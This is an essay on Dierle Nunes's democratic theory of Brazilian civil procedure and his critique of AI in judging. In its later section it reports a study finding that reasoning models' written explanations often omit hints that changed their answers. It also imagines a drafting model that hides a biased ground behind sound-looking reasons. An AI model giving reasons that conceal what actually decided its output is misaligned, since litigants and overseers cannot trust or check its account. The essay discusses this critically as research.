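# Dierle Nunes's democratic theory of court procedure and their critique of artificial intelligence in judging

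## Shared participation: the theory of the 2008 book

Dierle Nunes is a Brazilian scholar of civil procedure, the law governing how courts hear and decide non-criminal disputes. Nunes holds a doctorate from the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas) and La Sapienza in Rome, has worked as a lawyer, and by 2010 was teaching at PUC Minas and the Federal University of Minas Gerais. In the 2008 book *Processo jurisdicional democrático* ("Democratic judicial procedure"), Nunes argues that a court decision is legitimate only when the parties and the judge build it together. Nunes later applied that idea to the algorithms that Brazilian courts had begun to use.

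A single code governs civil procedure throughout Brazil. Picardi and Nunes (2011), in *O Código de Processo Civil Brasileiro*, trace its history from the first code, adopted in 1939 under the dictatorship of Getúlio Vargas, to the second, adopted in 1973 under a military government. The current one, the 2015 Code, is the first adopted under democracy. The Constitution of 1988 ranks above the Code and gives everyone access to the courts, a trial within a reasonable time, a reasoned decision and contradictory debate (*contraditório*), the right of each party to know what the other side alleges and to answer it. Any Brazilian judge may refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, so arguments about procedure soon become arguments about the Constitution.

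According to its table of contents, Nunes's book gives a history of civil procedure and then makes a proposal. Nunes restated the book's arguments in later articles, above all in *Processo, jurisdição e processualismo constitucional democrático na América Latina* (Nunes and Bahia 2010), written with the constitutional lawyer Alexandre Bahia. This section follows the order of the table of contents and takes the arguments from the articles.

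### From the liberal contest to procedural neoliberalism

Liberal procedure took shape in Europe after the French Revolution. The book identifies two technical features of it, formal equality and the dispositive principle. Formal equality means that the law treats the litigants as equals, whatever their means. Under the dispositive principle, the parties choose the claims and the evidence, and the judge rules on what they have presented. Money and skill matter a great deal in such a system. The justice minister who presented Brazil's 1939 Code described the liberal courtroom as a neutral field where private interests fought a "judicial duel" within purely technical rules.

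Socialised procedure was the reaction. The Austrian jurists Anton Menger and Franz Klein wanted the judge to make up for the weakness of poorer litigants, and Klein shaped the Austrian code of 1895 accordingly. Campos writes in *Cooperação processual como forma de garantir o Devido Processo Legal* that Klein's court was to help the parties clarify obscure requests and fill in missing details, so that nobody lost a claim through error or ignorance. The German jurist Oskar Bülow supplied a supporting doctrine. He held that where a statute allows several readings, the judge must choose the one that seems right, and that the state has approved the choice in advance. Nunes and Bahia cite this passage from Bülow when they reject the view of a lawsuit as a relation in which the judge stands above the parties and their debate is secondary.

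Brazil gave judges more power under Vargas. The 1939 Code told them to move cases along quickly and let them order evidence on their own initiative. Its drafter, Pedro Baptista Martins, openly linked party control with liberal individualism and judicial inquiry with authoritarianism, and defended the second pairing. The code's authoritarian origins prove little by themselves, however. Picardi and Nunes also describe how Enrico Tullio Liebman, a jurist who had left fascist Italy and taught in Brazil until 1946, studied the same code purely as technique, setting aside its politics.

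After the war, democrats also came to support an active judge. Their support peaked with the Florence access-to-justice project, which Mauro Cappelletti directed from 1973 with money from the Ford Foundation and Italy's National Research Council. Jurists from 23 countries answered a questionnaire on the failings of their legal systems, and the results filled four volumes. The general report called for legal aid, ways of suing over collective interests such as consumer protection and the environment, and simpler procedures and informal settlement. It also favoured oral hearings and more intervention by the judge. A Portuguese translation came out in 1988, the year of Brazil's new Constitution, and Brazilian reformers drew on it heavily.

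Nunes argues that Brazilian reform from the 1990s onward kept the strong judge but lost the social purpose, a result he calls procedural neoliberalism, or pseudo-socialisation. Picardi and Nunes tie it to the economic programme that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank urged on Latin America, and to a World Bank paper on the region's courts that, they argue, prioritised fast procedure and the protection of property. New rules let judges dismiss repetitive claims at the outset. Superior courts began to settle a legal "thesis" in a few selected cases and apply it to all the others. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, set numerical targets. The 2009 target asked courts to decide every case filed up to the end of 2005 by the end of that year. The CNJ's website carried a productivity counter, the *processômetro*. Nunes objects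 that such figures measure the speed of decisions but not their quality.

One lawsuit illustrates the complaint. In 2007 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of federal statute, used the claim of a single telephone subscriber, Camila Mendes Soares, to settle a dispute that affected more than 30 million people. Picardi and Nunes quote at length from the vote of Herman Benjamin, one of the judges. Benjamin wrote that several class actions on the same point were already pending, yet the court had picked the individual suit of a poor Black consumer from Rio Grande do Sul who could not afford to appear, and so the judges had heard what amounted to a monologue by the country's largest law firms.

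How far economic doctrine caused all this is harder to say. Nunes and Bahia's 2009 article *Processo constitucional* also gives a simpler explanation: the access reforms worked, the number of cases rose steeply, and legislators then cut access back, first to the superior courts and later even at first instance. People could also see for themselves, without being told by Washington, that the courts were slow. Virgílio (2013), in a dissertation that shares the main title of Nunes's book, *Processo jurisdicional democrático*, cites a survey of 1,588 people in seven metropolitan regions, most of whom rated the courts slow and expensive. Nunes's criticism of decisions without debate does not depend on the argument about neoliberalism and is probably more persuasive without it.

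### Shared participation and polycentrism

Nunes calls the alternative democratic constitutional proceduralism. Nunes and Bahia define it as a theory aimed at democratising civil procedure by criticising the liberal, socialised and pseudo-socialised models and by recovering the constitutional role of procedure as the structure in which decisions take form.

Shared participation (*comparticipação*) means that the parties, their lawyers and the judge share responsibility for forming the decision, as do public prosecutors and court staff when they have a part in the case. It goes with polycentrism (*policentrismo*), in which everyone has a role of some weight and neither the judge nor the parties dominate the procedure. The judge still gives the judgment, but must form it with the others, through a debate in which the parties can influence the result and no ground of decision takes them by surprise.

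Shared participation differs from party control because the rules bind the litigants too. Nunes and Bahia see procedure as protection against the mistakes of parties and lawyers as much as those of judges. Shared participation also differs from judge-led procedure because the decision must take the parties' arguments into account, whether or not the judge would have thought of them or finds them useful.

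Shared participation also has a wider, institutional sense. Nunes and Bahia complain that Brazil's legal professions are in conflict, each blaming the others for the state of the courts. They want the bar, the judges' associations and the CNJ to prepare their members to work together, and they prefer pilot projects to another hurried rewrite of the codes. Here they follow the German jurist Fritz Baur, who argued in 1965, before a major German reform, that the remedy had to come from everyone involved in a lawsuit.

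The core of the theory predates Nunes and comes from the Italian scholar Elio Fazzalari, who defined process as procedure in contradictory debate. A procedure is the series of steps a public body follows to reach a binding act. For Fazzalari, it becomes a process only if the people the act will affect take part in preparing it on an equal footing. On this view, a judge who dispenses with their participation has not conducted a lawsuit. Aroldo Plínio Gonçalves developed the idea in Brazil in 1992, calling for the most agile and democratic structure for forming a judgment, with the equal and symmetrical participation of those it affects.

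The Minas Gerais school, a circle of scholars around PUC Minas, combined this with the 1988 Constitution and the philosophy of Jürgen Habermas, who holds that law draws its legitimacy from a discussion open to those it binds. The combination is common in the school. Silvério Júnior (2012), a PUC Minas doctoral student at the time, makes it in *The constitutional process as dialogical discursive space of democracy*. Marques and Donato, in *Decisão penal no Estado Democrático à luz da hermenêutica filosófica*, apply polycentrism to criminal cases and assess a judgment's legitimacy by how far those concerned took part in building it. The subtitle of Nunes's book, "a critical analysis of procedural reforms", suggests that it added a history of reform told from this point of view.

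### The dispute over cooperation

The theory most closely resembles the cooperation model. Article 6 of the 2015 Code requires everyone in a lawsuit to cooperate to obtain a just and effective decision on the merits in reasonable time. *Bases para construção de um processo civil cooperativo* (Mitidiero, 2007), a thesis from the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, is an early Brazilian work on the model. Campos reports that Mitidiero distinguishes an "isonomic" procedure, in which the parties search for the truth, from an "asymmetrical" one, in which the judge searches for it on behalf of a superior state. In the cooperative procedure that Mitidiero prefers, state and community hold coordinate positions and seek a probable truth.

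That sounds much like polycentrism. The Minas Gerais scholars object to the powers over evidence that cooperation gives the judge. Mitidiero values the judge's own initiative in gathering evidence. Legal scholars in Portugal, whose law influenced the Brazilian rule, hold that cooperation obliges the judge to inquire, as well as to warn, clarify, consult and assist. Campos concludes that a judge with such powers remains the protagonist of the case, but Mitidiero denies that this follows. Other critics object to the word "cooperation" itself. Lenio Streck calls article 6 idealistic, since litigants go to court to win, and Lúcio Delfino fears that it allows judges to force cooperation on them. Ronaldo Brêtas, of the Minas Gerais school, would have preferred the legislature to write "shared participation" instead.

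Campos writes from the Minas Gerais side, and the other side describes itself in much the same terms. Lemos (2018), in *O “Caso Samarco” e a participação na tutela coletiva*, belongs to "value-based formalism", the school with which Mitidiero also identifies in their thesis. Lemos defines process by contradictory debate, asks for as much participation and influence as possible, and holds that the 2015 Code plainly follows that school. Pereira, in *A cooperação processual e o Código de Processo Civil de 2015*, treats cooperation as a product of the democratisation of procedure and a third way between party-led and judge-led procedure. So both camps want the parties to shape the decision. They disagree about whether the judge may seek evidence and how far a lawsuit exists to find the truth, though the disagreement is smaller than the polemics suggest.

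### The argument against judicial protagonism

Judicial protagonism is the view that good outcomes depend mainly on the judge's wisdom and initiative. Nunes devotes a chapter of the book to rejecting it, and the articles explain why.

Nunes and Bahia start by arguing that complex societies have no uniform values. Members of these societies differ over ethics, morals and religion, and can agree only on the procedure for arguing out their differences, a point that Nunes and Bahia take from Habermas. Those who trust in the judge, they write, expect the judge to sense and apply values that the whole of society shares, but since there are no such values, a judge who claims to speak for society is likely to be expressing personal values.

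Part of this is a factual claim, and the article gives some evidence for it. Its examples include abortion and same-sex unions, and it cites a newspaper count of more than twenty bills on gay rights in sixteen years, none of which Congress had put to a vote. The rest is a philosophical argument, and it has a gap, because people who disagree about abortion may also disagree about court procedure. Nunes can answer that the Constitution has settled the main procedural rights for everyone. But it also lists many substantive rights, and a defender of the active judge can appeal to those just as fairly.

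Nunes and Bahia want courts to protect minorities when the legislature will not act, though only as a last resort. They reject the idea that judges should settle such questions by personal conviction. They also warn that conservative litigants can use the courts in the same way, and note that some had already sued to stop university quotas for Black students and the demarcation of Indigenous land.

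Nunes and Bahia also argue that judges need the other participants' knowledge, because nobody can believe that every judge is fully trained in law, administration, politics, economics, philosophy and sociology. This premise is empirical, but plausible enough to accept without a survey. They add that faith in the judge's special virtues has become a nightmare for judges themselves, who must produce decisions on an industrial scale without adequate infrastructure. These arguments support a duty to listen, but they do not show that the parties will supply what the judge lacks, since two mediocre lawyers may miss the same point.

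The premise that most needs evidence is that decisions made without debate are wrong more often and so lead to more appeals. Nunes and Bahia say other countries have already noticed that thin debate at first instance makes appeals both necessary and likely to succeed, while judgments that follow a full debate are appealed less and upheld more often. They give no figures for those countries. They admit that Brazil has no reliable data, and they cite scattered reports of reversal rates above 20%, with a reference to a news item on the labour courts. Such rates show that appeal courts change many judgments, but not that lack of debate is the reason, because they don't separate cases in which the parties discussed the decisive point from those in which they didn't. A reversal may also mean only that two courts read the law differently.

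The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters to the theory because it is Nunes's answer to the objection that debate takes too much time. If it were false, legitimacy would be the only justification for shared participation, and defenders of the theory would have to say how much delay is acceptable for the sake of legitimacy.

### Unequal parties

The main opponents in this dispute are the instrumentalists, who see procedure as a tool for ends outside itself. Cândido Rangel Dinamarco published the leading Brazilian version of this theory in 1987. According to Picardi and Nunes, he puts the court's power to decide at the centre of procedural theory and expects judges to intervene for social, political and economic purposes. Picardi and Nunes reply that Klein had proposed the same purposes in 1901, and that Dinamarco's theory allows judges to apply the law on their own.

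A defender of the active judge could accept most of what Nunes says about values and knowledge and still raise a serious objection, that a right to influence the decision is only about as effective as the lawyer who exercises it. Equal speaking time favours a telephone company over a poor subscriber, and if the judge may not step in, the procedure is the old liberal contest between the parties, now called democratic. The Soares case, which Picardi and Nunes use against hasty standard decisions, supports this objection nearly as well, because Soares had the right to file written arguments and to have a lawyer speak before the court but lacked the money to use it.

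Nunes replies that the theory limits lone decision-making without returning to formalism. Nunes and Bahia call form for its own sake a step backwards and would keep only those techniques that serve a constitutional guarantee. They say it is a fallacy to equate more constitutional procedure with more formality, because procedure exists to secure the participation of those affected and to check the arguments that a judge has found alone. Picardi and Nunes also doubt whether judges can compensate for inequality. Even the World Bank paper they criticise reported that judges in the region were often unprepared for the office, and a judge with a numerical target has little time to look after the weaker side.

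The first part of this reply deals with the charge of formalism, which is not quite the charge that the Soares case raises. The second part depends on circumstances, since a better-trained judge with fewer cases might well do what Klein hoped. Where Nunes and Bahia address inequality, they look mostly outside the individual case, to public policies for wider access to justice and to better preparation of lawyers and judges. These measures would help future litigants more than the one now before the court.

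Shared participation still allows an active judge. Its definition does not stop a judge from telling a badly represented party that the claim has a gap, so long as the other side hears this and can respond. But a judge who noticed the gap and repaired it privately while writing the judgment would be deciding alone, which would be wrong under the theory even if the weaker party won.

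## Contradictory debate and reasoned decisions

A ruling of that kind is a surprise decision, because it rests on a ground that the parties had no chance to discuss. Shared participation would be little more than an ideal if the losing side could not challenge such a ruling. Nunes therefore ties the theory to two constitutional rights, contradictory debate and a reasoned decision, which Nunes and Bahia locate in articles 5 and 93. Nunes developed a more demanding reading of each with Humberto Theodoro Júnior, a retired appeal judge and professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais.

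### Being heard and having influence

In its formal version, contradictory debate ends once each side has heard the other and answered, and the judge may then decide on some other basis. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes (2009), in *Princípio do contraditório*, call this kind of participation fictitious. Following Nicola Picardi, the Italian co-author of Nunes's history of the Brazilian codes, they trace this formal version to the Prussian procedural code of 1781, which placed the judge above litigants who had no lawyers. By the 1930s some European jurists thought that a court could reach a just decision without debate, and a group of writers in Nazi Germany wanted to remove debate from civil cases.

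The substantive version developed in West Germany after the war. In 1954 Baur described the right to be heard as a chance to influence the decision, and the Federal Constitutional Court came to read the German constitution the same way. On this reading, each party may take a position on any question of fact or law that could affect the outcome, and the judge must raise such questions for discussion before ruling on them. This goes further than Fazzalari's account, in which the parties debate each other and the judge, who has no interest in the dispute, does not take part. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes adopt the German position, so for them the right binds the judge as well as the opposing party.

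A ban on surprise decisions follows, since the parties cannot influence a decision on a point they do not know is at issue. Judges may still raise some questions without a request, such as the court's jurisdiction or the expiry of a time limit, but they must put these questions to the parties before deciding them. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes warn that even an official summary of settled case law can cause surprise if the judge relies on one that neither side has discussed.

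They hold that a surprise decision is void if the undiscussed point was a necessary premise of it. They add that the losing party must show harm, meaning that it had something to say that might have changed the outcome. Italian judges had reached a similar position after some hesitation. In 2001 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, held a judgment void because the judge had questioned the validity of an administrative act without consulting the parties. In 2005 it refused such relief on the ground that no statute provided for it. Later that year it allowed it again, but asked appellants to state what they would have done if consulted.

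The test of harm discourages losing parties from using the rule merely to delay, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. If a decision is legitimate because those it affects took part, then a court wrongs a party by excluding it, even when that party had nothing decisive to add. The test makes more sense if the purpose of debate is to avoid mistakes.

### Why influence needs reasons

A party can tell whether and how a judge considered its argument only from the written reasons. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes therefore hold that a reasoned decision must analyse the parties' arguments adequately and reach a conclusion consistent with that analysis. They object to judges who use the reasons merely to give formal justification to a view they held before the debate began. No rule can prevent this entirely, because a judge may decide early and still answer every argument carefully. But the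 losing party can challenge a written answer, and an appeal court can check it.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, which has the final word on the Constitution, recognised in 2004 that a court must both take note of a party's arguments and weigh them seriously. The opinion, by Gilmar Mendes, borrows from German doctrine. Mendes derives the duty to give reasons from the obligation to weigh arguments. A judge who lists an argument in the summary of the case but decides without returning to it has shown only that they took note of it. To answer the argument, the judge has to explain why it fails, for example because the evidence does not support it or the rule it relies on does not apply. Oliveira Junior, in *Devido processo legal*, makes the same point by adding "consideration" to the traditional pair of information and reaction.

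A judge may give long reasons without answering the parties' arguments. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes are concerned with expressions such as "proportionality" and "the superiority of the public interest", which a judge can use to justify almost any result. In their view, debate about the particular case gives these expressions a definite meaning and so limits how a judge can use them.

### From the article to the 2015 Code

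The 1973 Code had no general rule against surprise decisions. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes thought Brazil did not need one, because the Constitution was enough and the Code already contained specific rules to the same effect. For instance, a judge had to hear the claimant before accepting a defendant's argument that the case should end without a ruling on the merits.

A chance to write a general rule came within months, when the president of the Senate appointed a commission of jurists in September 2009 to draft a new code. Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas “Novo CPC”* (2009) lists Theodoro Júnior as a member but not Dierle Nunes (the Elpídio Donizetti Nunes on the list is someone else). The commission's draft became Senate bill 166/2010 and then PL 8046/2010 in the Chamber of Deputies.

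The Chamber divided the work among several rapporteurs. Efraim Filho reported on the opening part, which contains the fundamental rules, and Goergen, in *Relatório Parcial*, on the part that covers proceedings up to judgment. A committee record from Câmara dos Deputados (2011) lists seven jurists who helped Goergen without pay. They include Mitidiero and Carlos Alberto Alvaro de Oliveira, but not Nunes. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes had credited Alvaro de Oliveira with a recent Brazilian account of the same modern view of contradictory debate. Nunes's professional biographies list Nunes as a member of the group of jurists that advised the Chamber on the bill. Nunes therefore took part as one of many, which is no basis for calling Nunes the author of any particular article.

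The texts also suggest that these provisions had several contributors. Senado Federal's *Quadro comparativo do Código de Processo Civil* (2014) compares the two houses' versions. The ban on decisions based on undiscussed grounds was already in the Senate's version, while the detailed list of defects in reasoning came from the Chamber. Calvert (2020) observes in *Efetividade do contraditório e vedação de decisão-surpresa no Código de Processo Civil* that the ban also followed a trend in legal scholarship and foreign law.

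Article 9 of the 2015 Code forbids a decision against a party whom the court has not first heard, with exceptions for urgent orders and a few other cases. Under article 10, no judge at any level may decide on a ground on which the parties have had no opportunity to comment, even if it is a matter that the judge must decide without a request. Article 489(1) defines inadequate reasons. A decision counts as unreasoned if the judge:

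- cites, copies or paraphrases a statute without explaining its relation to the case;
- uses vague legal concepts without explaining why they apply;
- gives reasons that would justify any other decision;
- fails to address every argument in the case that could, in theory, undermine the conclusion;
- cites a precedent or official summary of case law without identifying its decisive grounds and showing that the case fits them;
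- departs from a precedent, summary or line of case law that a party has invoked, without showing that the case differs or that the courts have abandoned it.

The Code treats each of these defects as an omission. A party can therefore file a motion for clarification (*embargos de declaração*), asking the same court to complete its decision, and can then appeal. Nunes and Viana (2017) describe the result as a duty to give analytical reasons and hold that the legislature chose a model of shared participation. Some judges agree, including Florentino (2020), a state judge in Alagoas, who in *Do princípio do contraditório no sistema processual civil vigente* considers this reading a safer guide than theories that leave more to the judge's sense of justice.

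### A claim that is out of time

Suppose a builder sues a client in March 2024 over a written debt that fell due in January 2018. The client replies that the work was defective. While preparing the judgment, the judge notices that the five-year limit for such debts seems to have expired in January 2023. Neither side has raised this, but Brazilian judges may do so on their own initiative.

Before ruling, the judge must put the point to both parties and specify when the debt fell due, when the lawsuit was filed and which time limit seems to apply. A general invitation to comment would not be enough, because the builder would not know what to address. With proper notice, the builder might produce an email from June 2020 in which the client admitted the debt and asked for more time. An unequivocal admission restarts the time limit, so the builder would have had until June 2025 to sue. The client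 may also want to respond, since a debtor can waive a time limit once it has expired.

In a surprise decision, the judge would dismiss the claim as out of time, and the builder would learn of the problem from the judgment. On appeal, the builder could attach the email, which would satisfy the test of harm. A builder with no email and no other answer would probably fail.

If the judge hears the parties and still finds the claim out of time, then to give adequate reasons the judge must identify the time limit, explain when it began to run and deal with the email. The judge might explain, for example, that the client had asked only for a copy of the invoice, which does not admit the debt. Merely writing that the builder relies on an email but that the limit has expired does not answer the builder's argument. The judge may leave the alleged defects aside, because they could not change the result.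 If the email means the claim is in time, however, the defects become the main issue.

The Code has an exception that weakens this protection. A judge who sees that a claim is out of time may dismiss it before summoning the defendant, and article 487 exempts such dismissals from the duty to hear the parties first. Article 10 has no such exemption, so the builder could argue that the judge should at least have consulted the claimant. Theodoro Júnior and Nunes would also argue that the Constitution itself requires the debate.

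### Caseload and the narrower reading

Many judges thought the new duties would slow them down. Before the Code took effect, the national school for judges, ENFAM, held the seminar *O Poder Judiciário e o Novo Código de Processo Civil*. Its participants approved a series of statements on how to read the Code. They agreed that a judge need not hear the parties when their response could not influence the outcome, and that a new legal ground causes no surprise if it rests on evidence the parties have debated. The second statement is very broad. All the relevant dates in the builder's case are in the file, so if article 487 did not separately require a hearing, a judge could present the time bar as a legal conclusion from debated evidence.

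The training school of the Minas Gerais state court, Escola Judicial Desembargador Edésio Fernandes (2016), printed the judges' statements together with those of the Permanent Forum of Civil Proceduralists, a scholars' group. The Forum disagrees with the judges and holds that a judge must consult the parties before applying a legal rule they did not invoke. But OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso section of the bar, reports that some scholars would skip debate when a court plainly lacks jurisdiction, to save time.

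The caseload objection is stronger against article 489. Consulting the parties on a new point requires one order and a short wait, but answering every argument that might matter takes up the judge's time in every contested case. *A teoria da argumentação de Chaïm Perelman na fundamentação das decisões judiciais*, a 2022 article, describes the task of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) as reconciling article 489 with the right to a trial within a reasonable time. The STJ's view matters more because, as Theodoro Júnior and Nunes complained in 2009, the Supreme Federal Court usually declined to hear claims about contradictory debate on the ground that any breach of the Constitution was only indirect.

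In 2016, ruling on a motion for clarification (EDcl no MS 21.315), the STJ held that judges need not answer every question the parties raise once they have found a sufficient reason for the decision, and that they must address only those capable of undermining the conclusion. The first proposition comes from case law under the 1973 Code, while the second is close to the wording of the Code. The two can conflict. In the builder's case, the dates and the five-year limit are a sufficient reason to dismiss the claim, but the email could undermine that conclusion. A court may therefore ignore the email under the first proposition but must address it under the second.

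Later rulings use similarly flexible language. In a case about an article offensive to the Indigenous peoples of Mato Grosso do Sul, the STJ found no breach of article 489 because the lower court had examined the question and given reasons, as far as the dispute required. In a suit by relatives of a public servant who died in the 2003 rocket accident at Alcântara, the STJ rejected an allegation of omission because the lower court had settled the dispute in a properly reasoned decision. These formulas allow a full answer to the losing side but do not guarantee one.

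Critics reply that the legislature wrote article 489 to overturn the old case law. The Forum states that a judge must address every allegation that could in theory undermine the decision, not only give the grounds that support it. This is the better reading of the text, though it does not support critics who want judges to answer every argument, relevant or not. Much therefore depends on which arguments could change the result. Guzella (2016), in *A motivação dos provimentos jurisdicionais*, uses an argument's capacity to change the result as the test of whether a decision is void.

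On caseload, Theodoro Júnior and Nunes repeat Nunes's usual answer that thin debate leads to more appeals, and add that it also leads to repeated motions for clarification. They cite two German jurists, Rolf Bender and Christoph Strecker, who blamed surprise decisions for the disproportionate number of appeals against first-instance judgments in West Germany. This claim supports article 10 better than article 489, because it concerns surprise rather than unanswered arguments. More practically, they suggest using the preliminary hearing to settle which points are really in dispute, which would leave the judge fewer arguments to answer at the end.

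Federal judges in Pernambuco also tried to limit the work of giving reasons. Seção Judiciária de PE's *Enunciados aprovados* (2015) extends the duties of article 489 to the parties' own petitions. This suits shared participation well, because a lawyer who wants a specific answer has to write a specific argument. The same statement excuses judges from commenting on a thesis that is logically incompatible with the reasons they have given. This exception needs care, because the builder's argument about the email is incompatible with a finding that the claim is out of time, but the judge still has to answer it.

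## Why Nunes opposes giving the decision to a machine

Answering every argument that matters takes time, and Brazilian judges can now save some of it by using software that reads the filings and drafts the judgment. Nunes began warning in 2018 against leaving the decision itself to machines, several years before any program could write a passable judgment. In January of that year, Nunes and Antônio Aurélio de Souza Viana published a short article whose title calls it "very dangerous" to transfer a strictly decision-making function to machines. Flores and Santos (2021) report in *Direito e inteligência artificial* that the two complained that Brazilian jurists, delighted by gains in speed and output, were ignoring the risks of algorithms, above all in judicial rulings.

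A longer article by Nunes and Ana Luiza Marques followed in November 2018. Its title translates as "Artificial intelligence and procedural law: algorithmic bias and the risks of giving machines a decision-making function".

### Bias in the model and in the data

In the passages that Flores and Santos quote, Nunes and Marques trace bias to two stages in making a system. The first is design. A model simplifies a process, and its programmers choose what information it will receive. Their choices reflect their own aims and priorities, and whatever they leave out becomes a blind spot. Some blind spots are harmless, but others leave the system without facts it needs to assess a situation correctly.

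The second stage is training, when the machine searches past data for patterns that let it predict results. The data come from a society full of inequality and exclusion. Nunes and Marques cite researchers at Oxford, who point out that an accurate classifier will reproduce any discriminatory pattern in its data. An accurate system can therefore still be biased. If claimants with bad lawyers had usually lost a court's old consumer cases, a system trained on those cases might learn to predict defeat from a short or clumsy petition, and its predictions would be accurate when measured against the old judgments.

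Nunes and Marques want courts to introduce such tools carefully, after exhaustive debate about how to train them with as little bias as possible. A court could meet this demand and still let a machine decide. The stricter conclusion that a machine should not decide needs support from Nunes's theory of procedure.

*A technological shift in procedural law (from automation to transformation)* (Nunes, 2020) loosely connects the theory to the technology. The article comes from a research group named after democratic constitutional proceduralism and cites the 2008 book three times. The first citation supports the case against judicial protagonism. The second concerns procedural neoliberalism, which Nunes mentions as a risk when discussing online platforms for settling disputes. The third supports the claim that citizens must be the protagonists of procedural law.

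Nunes cites the 2018 article with Marques when discussing opacity in the article, rather than any of these sources. Nunes uses "opacity" to mean not understanding how a system reached its results. Nunes also writes that people who believe technology is neutral underestimate its opacity, the faults in the data, and the widening gap between those who litigate constantly and those who do so once. Readers can easily connect opacity to the theory of the 2008 book, but they have to make the connection themselves.

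### The argument from influence

The following is a reconstruction. Nunes does not set the argument out in this form.

1. A court's decision binds people legitimately only if those it affects could influence it.
2. They could influence it only if the court considered their arguments and answered them in its reasons.
3. If nobody can inspect how a system gets from the case file to a result, nobody can be sure that it considered the arguments.
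4. A court may not bind people by a decision when it cannot give them this assurance.
5. Such a system may therefore not decide cases.

Flores and Santos make a similar point when they write that democratic constitutional proceduralism does not let a court hide the premises of a machine's decision from the parties. They argue that hiding them would violate contradictory debate and the right to a full defence.

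The argument depends heavily on the premise about assurance. Without it, the argument shows only that the parties may have had no influence, not that they had none. Brazilian law gives the premise some support, because article 489 treats a judgment that does not address a serious argument as unreasoned even if the judge considered it, so courts are already expected to show that they considered such arguments.

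This argument applies even if the data are unbiased. Suppose a court removed every discriminatory pattern from its records, and a system trained on them decided as accurately as the best judges. The objection about bias would be much weaker, but the losing party still could not tell whether its argument had affected the decision. A system can also be biased when anyone can inspect it, as with a published formula that deducted points from claimants in poor districts.

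Better data may be hard to get. Nunes quotes the philosophers Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim, who argue that a system with flawless decision rules would still learn from data produced by long-standing injustice. Barth goes further in *É Possível Evitar Vieses Algorítmicos?*, arguing that a system can escape bias only if it understands how human activities are structured, which requires solving the old problem of giving machines common sense. Current models handle everyday situations that earlier ones could not, so this obstacle looks smaller than it did, though a system that understands a prejudice may still act on it.

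Bias matters to a theory of procedure as well as to a theory of equality, because in court it often occurs together with opacity. If a claimant's address changes the result and opacity hides this from everyone, the judgment is a surprise decision, and the claimant cannot appeal against a factor that never appears in the reasons.

### When the machine writes the reasons

Nunes and Marques wrote about systems that find patterns and predict results. A reader in 2018 could picture a machine that returned a verdict or a score without reasons, and such a machine would fail the second premise. Current models read the filings, list the arguments on each side and answer each one in writing. If article 489 requires only a text that deals with the parties' arguments, a machine can often produce it, perhaps more thoroughly than a judge with thousands of cases.

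The Brazilian federal judge Oscar Valente Cardoso thinks such a text may be an imitation. In *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial*, Cardoso (2026) calls the danger "apparent algorithmic reasoning", meaning a coherent and technically correct judgment that does not come from real engagement with the arguments in the case. Cardoso writes that a language model generates what is probable, which is not necessarily what is justified, and that reasons are part of deciding, not a defence the judge writes afterwards.

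Cardoso makes a legal argument, and the description of how models work is too simple to settle the matter. A system trained to produce probable text may still have to follow an argument to continue it well. It is more useful to ask whether the reasons a model writes show what produced its answer, which researchers can test.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be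 longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and multiple-choice tests differ from lawsuits, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a drafting tool in a Brazilian court would omit its real grounds. They show that a model can give fluent reasons that leave out what decided its answer.

In the builder's case, the claim seems out of time until an email from the client turns up. A model might dismiss the claim because small builders usually lost such cases in its training data, and then write a sound paragraph explaining that the email asked only for a copy of the invoice. The judgment would appear to address the builder's argument. Someone who values debate only as a way of avoiding mistakes may not mind, provided the paragraph is correct. On Nunes's view, the builder has still been wronged, because no email, however clear, would have changed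 the result.

### What explanations can show

Explainable AI techniques reveal what drove a model's output. In *From “Black Box” to “Glass Box”*, Alves and Andrade discuss them as a way to reduce opacity and bias in systems built on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Otávio Morato de Andrade also wrote on the subject with Nunes. In the subtitle of *O uso da inteligência artificial explicável enquanto ferramenta para compreender decisões automatizadas* (2023), the two ask whether explainable AI might make algorithmic models more legitimate and reliable. The question fits Nunes's theory because opacity is what makes a machine's decision suspect.

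A simple way to test a system is to change one part of the input and run it again. A court could submit the builder's file with and without the email, several times each because a model's answers can vary, and compare the results. It could also replace the builder's name or address and check that the result stays the same. No court can do this with a judge, who cannot forget the email and decide again. In this respect a machine is easier to inspect than a person, which counts against the premise that nobody can examine how it reaches a result.

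The test has limits. If the result stays the same without the email, the system may have ignored it or had another sufficient ground. If the result changes, the email mattered, but perhaps for a bad reason, such as its angry tone. Researchers can look inside the model for more detail, but the causes they find are not yet legal reasons. Finding that the word "invoice" made dismissal more likely, for example, would explain an output without justifying it. A losing party needs a legal justification and some ground for believing that it contributed to the result.

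Flores and Santos want mechanisms that let anyone understand algorithmic systems, so that people can learn which factors decided their case and use them in an appeal. That is a high standard, because a party would need access to the system or to an expert who had such access. The telephone company could afford the expert more easily than the subscriber could. Explainability could therefore widen the inequality between litigants that worries Nunes.

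### Judges are biased and opaque too

A defender of machine judging can object that the reconstructed argument also applies to human judges. Nobody can inspect a judge's thoughts either, and a judge who dislikes a witness can still write impeccable reasons. If the machine is disqualified because nobody can inspect how it reaches a result, the judge seems to be disqualified too.

Nunes can hardly claim that judges are free of such faults. In the same year as the article with Marques, Nunes published a book on cognitive bias with Natanael Lud and Flávio Pedron, *Desconfiando da (im)parcialidade dos sujeitos processuais* ("Distrusting the (im)partiality of the participants in procedure"). It describes how heuristics, mental shortcuts for deciding quickly, distort decisions and make people overlook relevant information. According to its subtitle, the book also offers ways to reduce these effects.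 Nunes treats this research as one of several changes that have shaken lawyers' confidence in rational judging.

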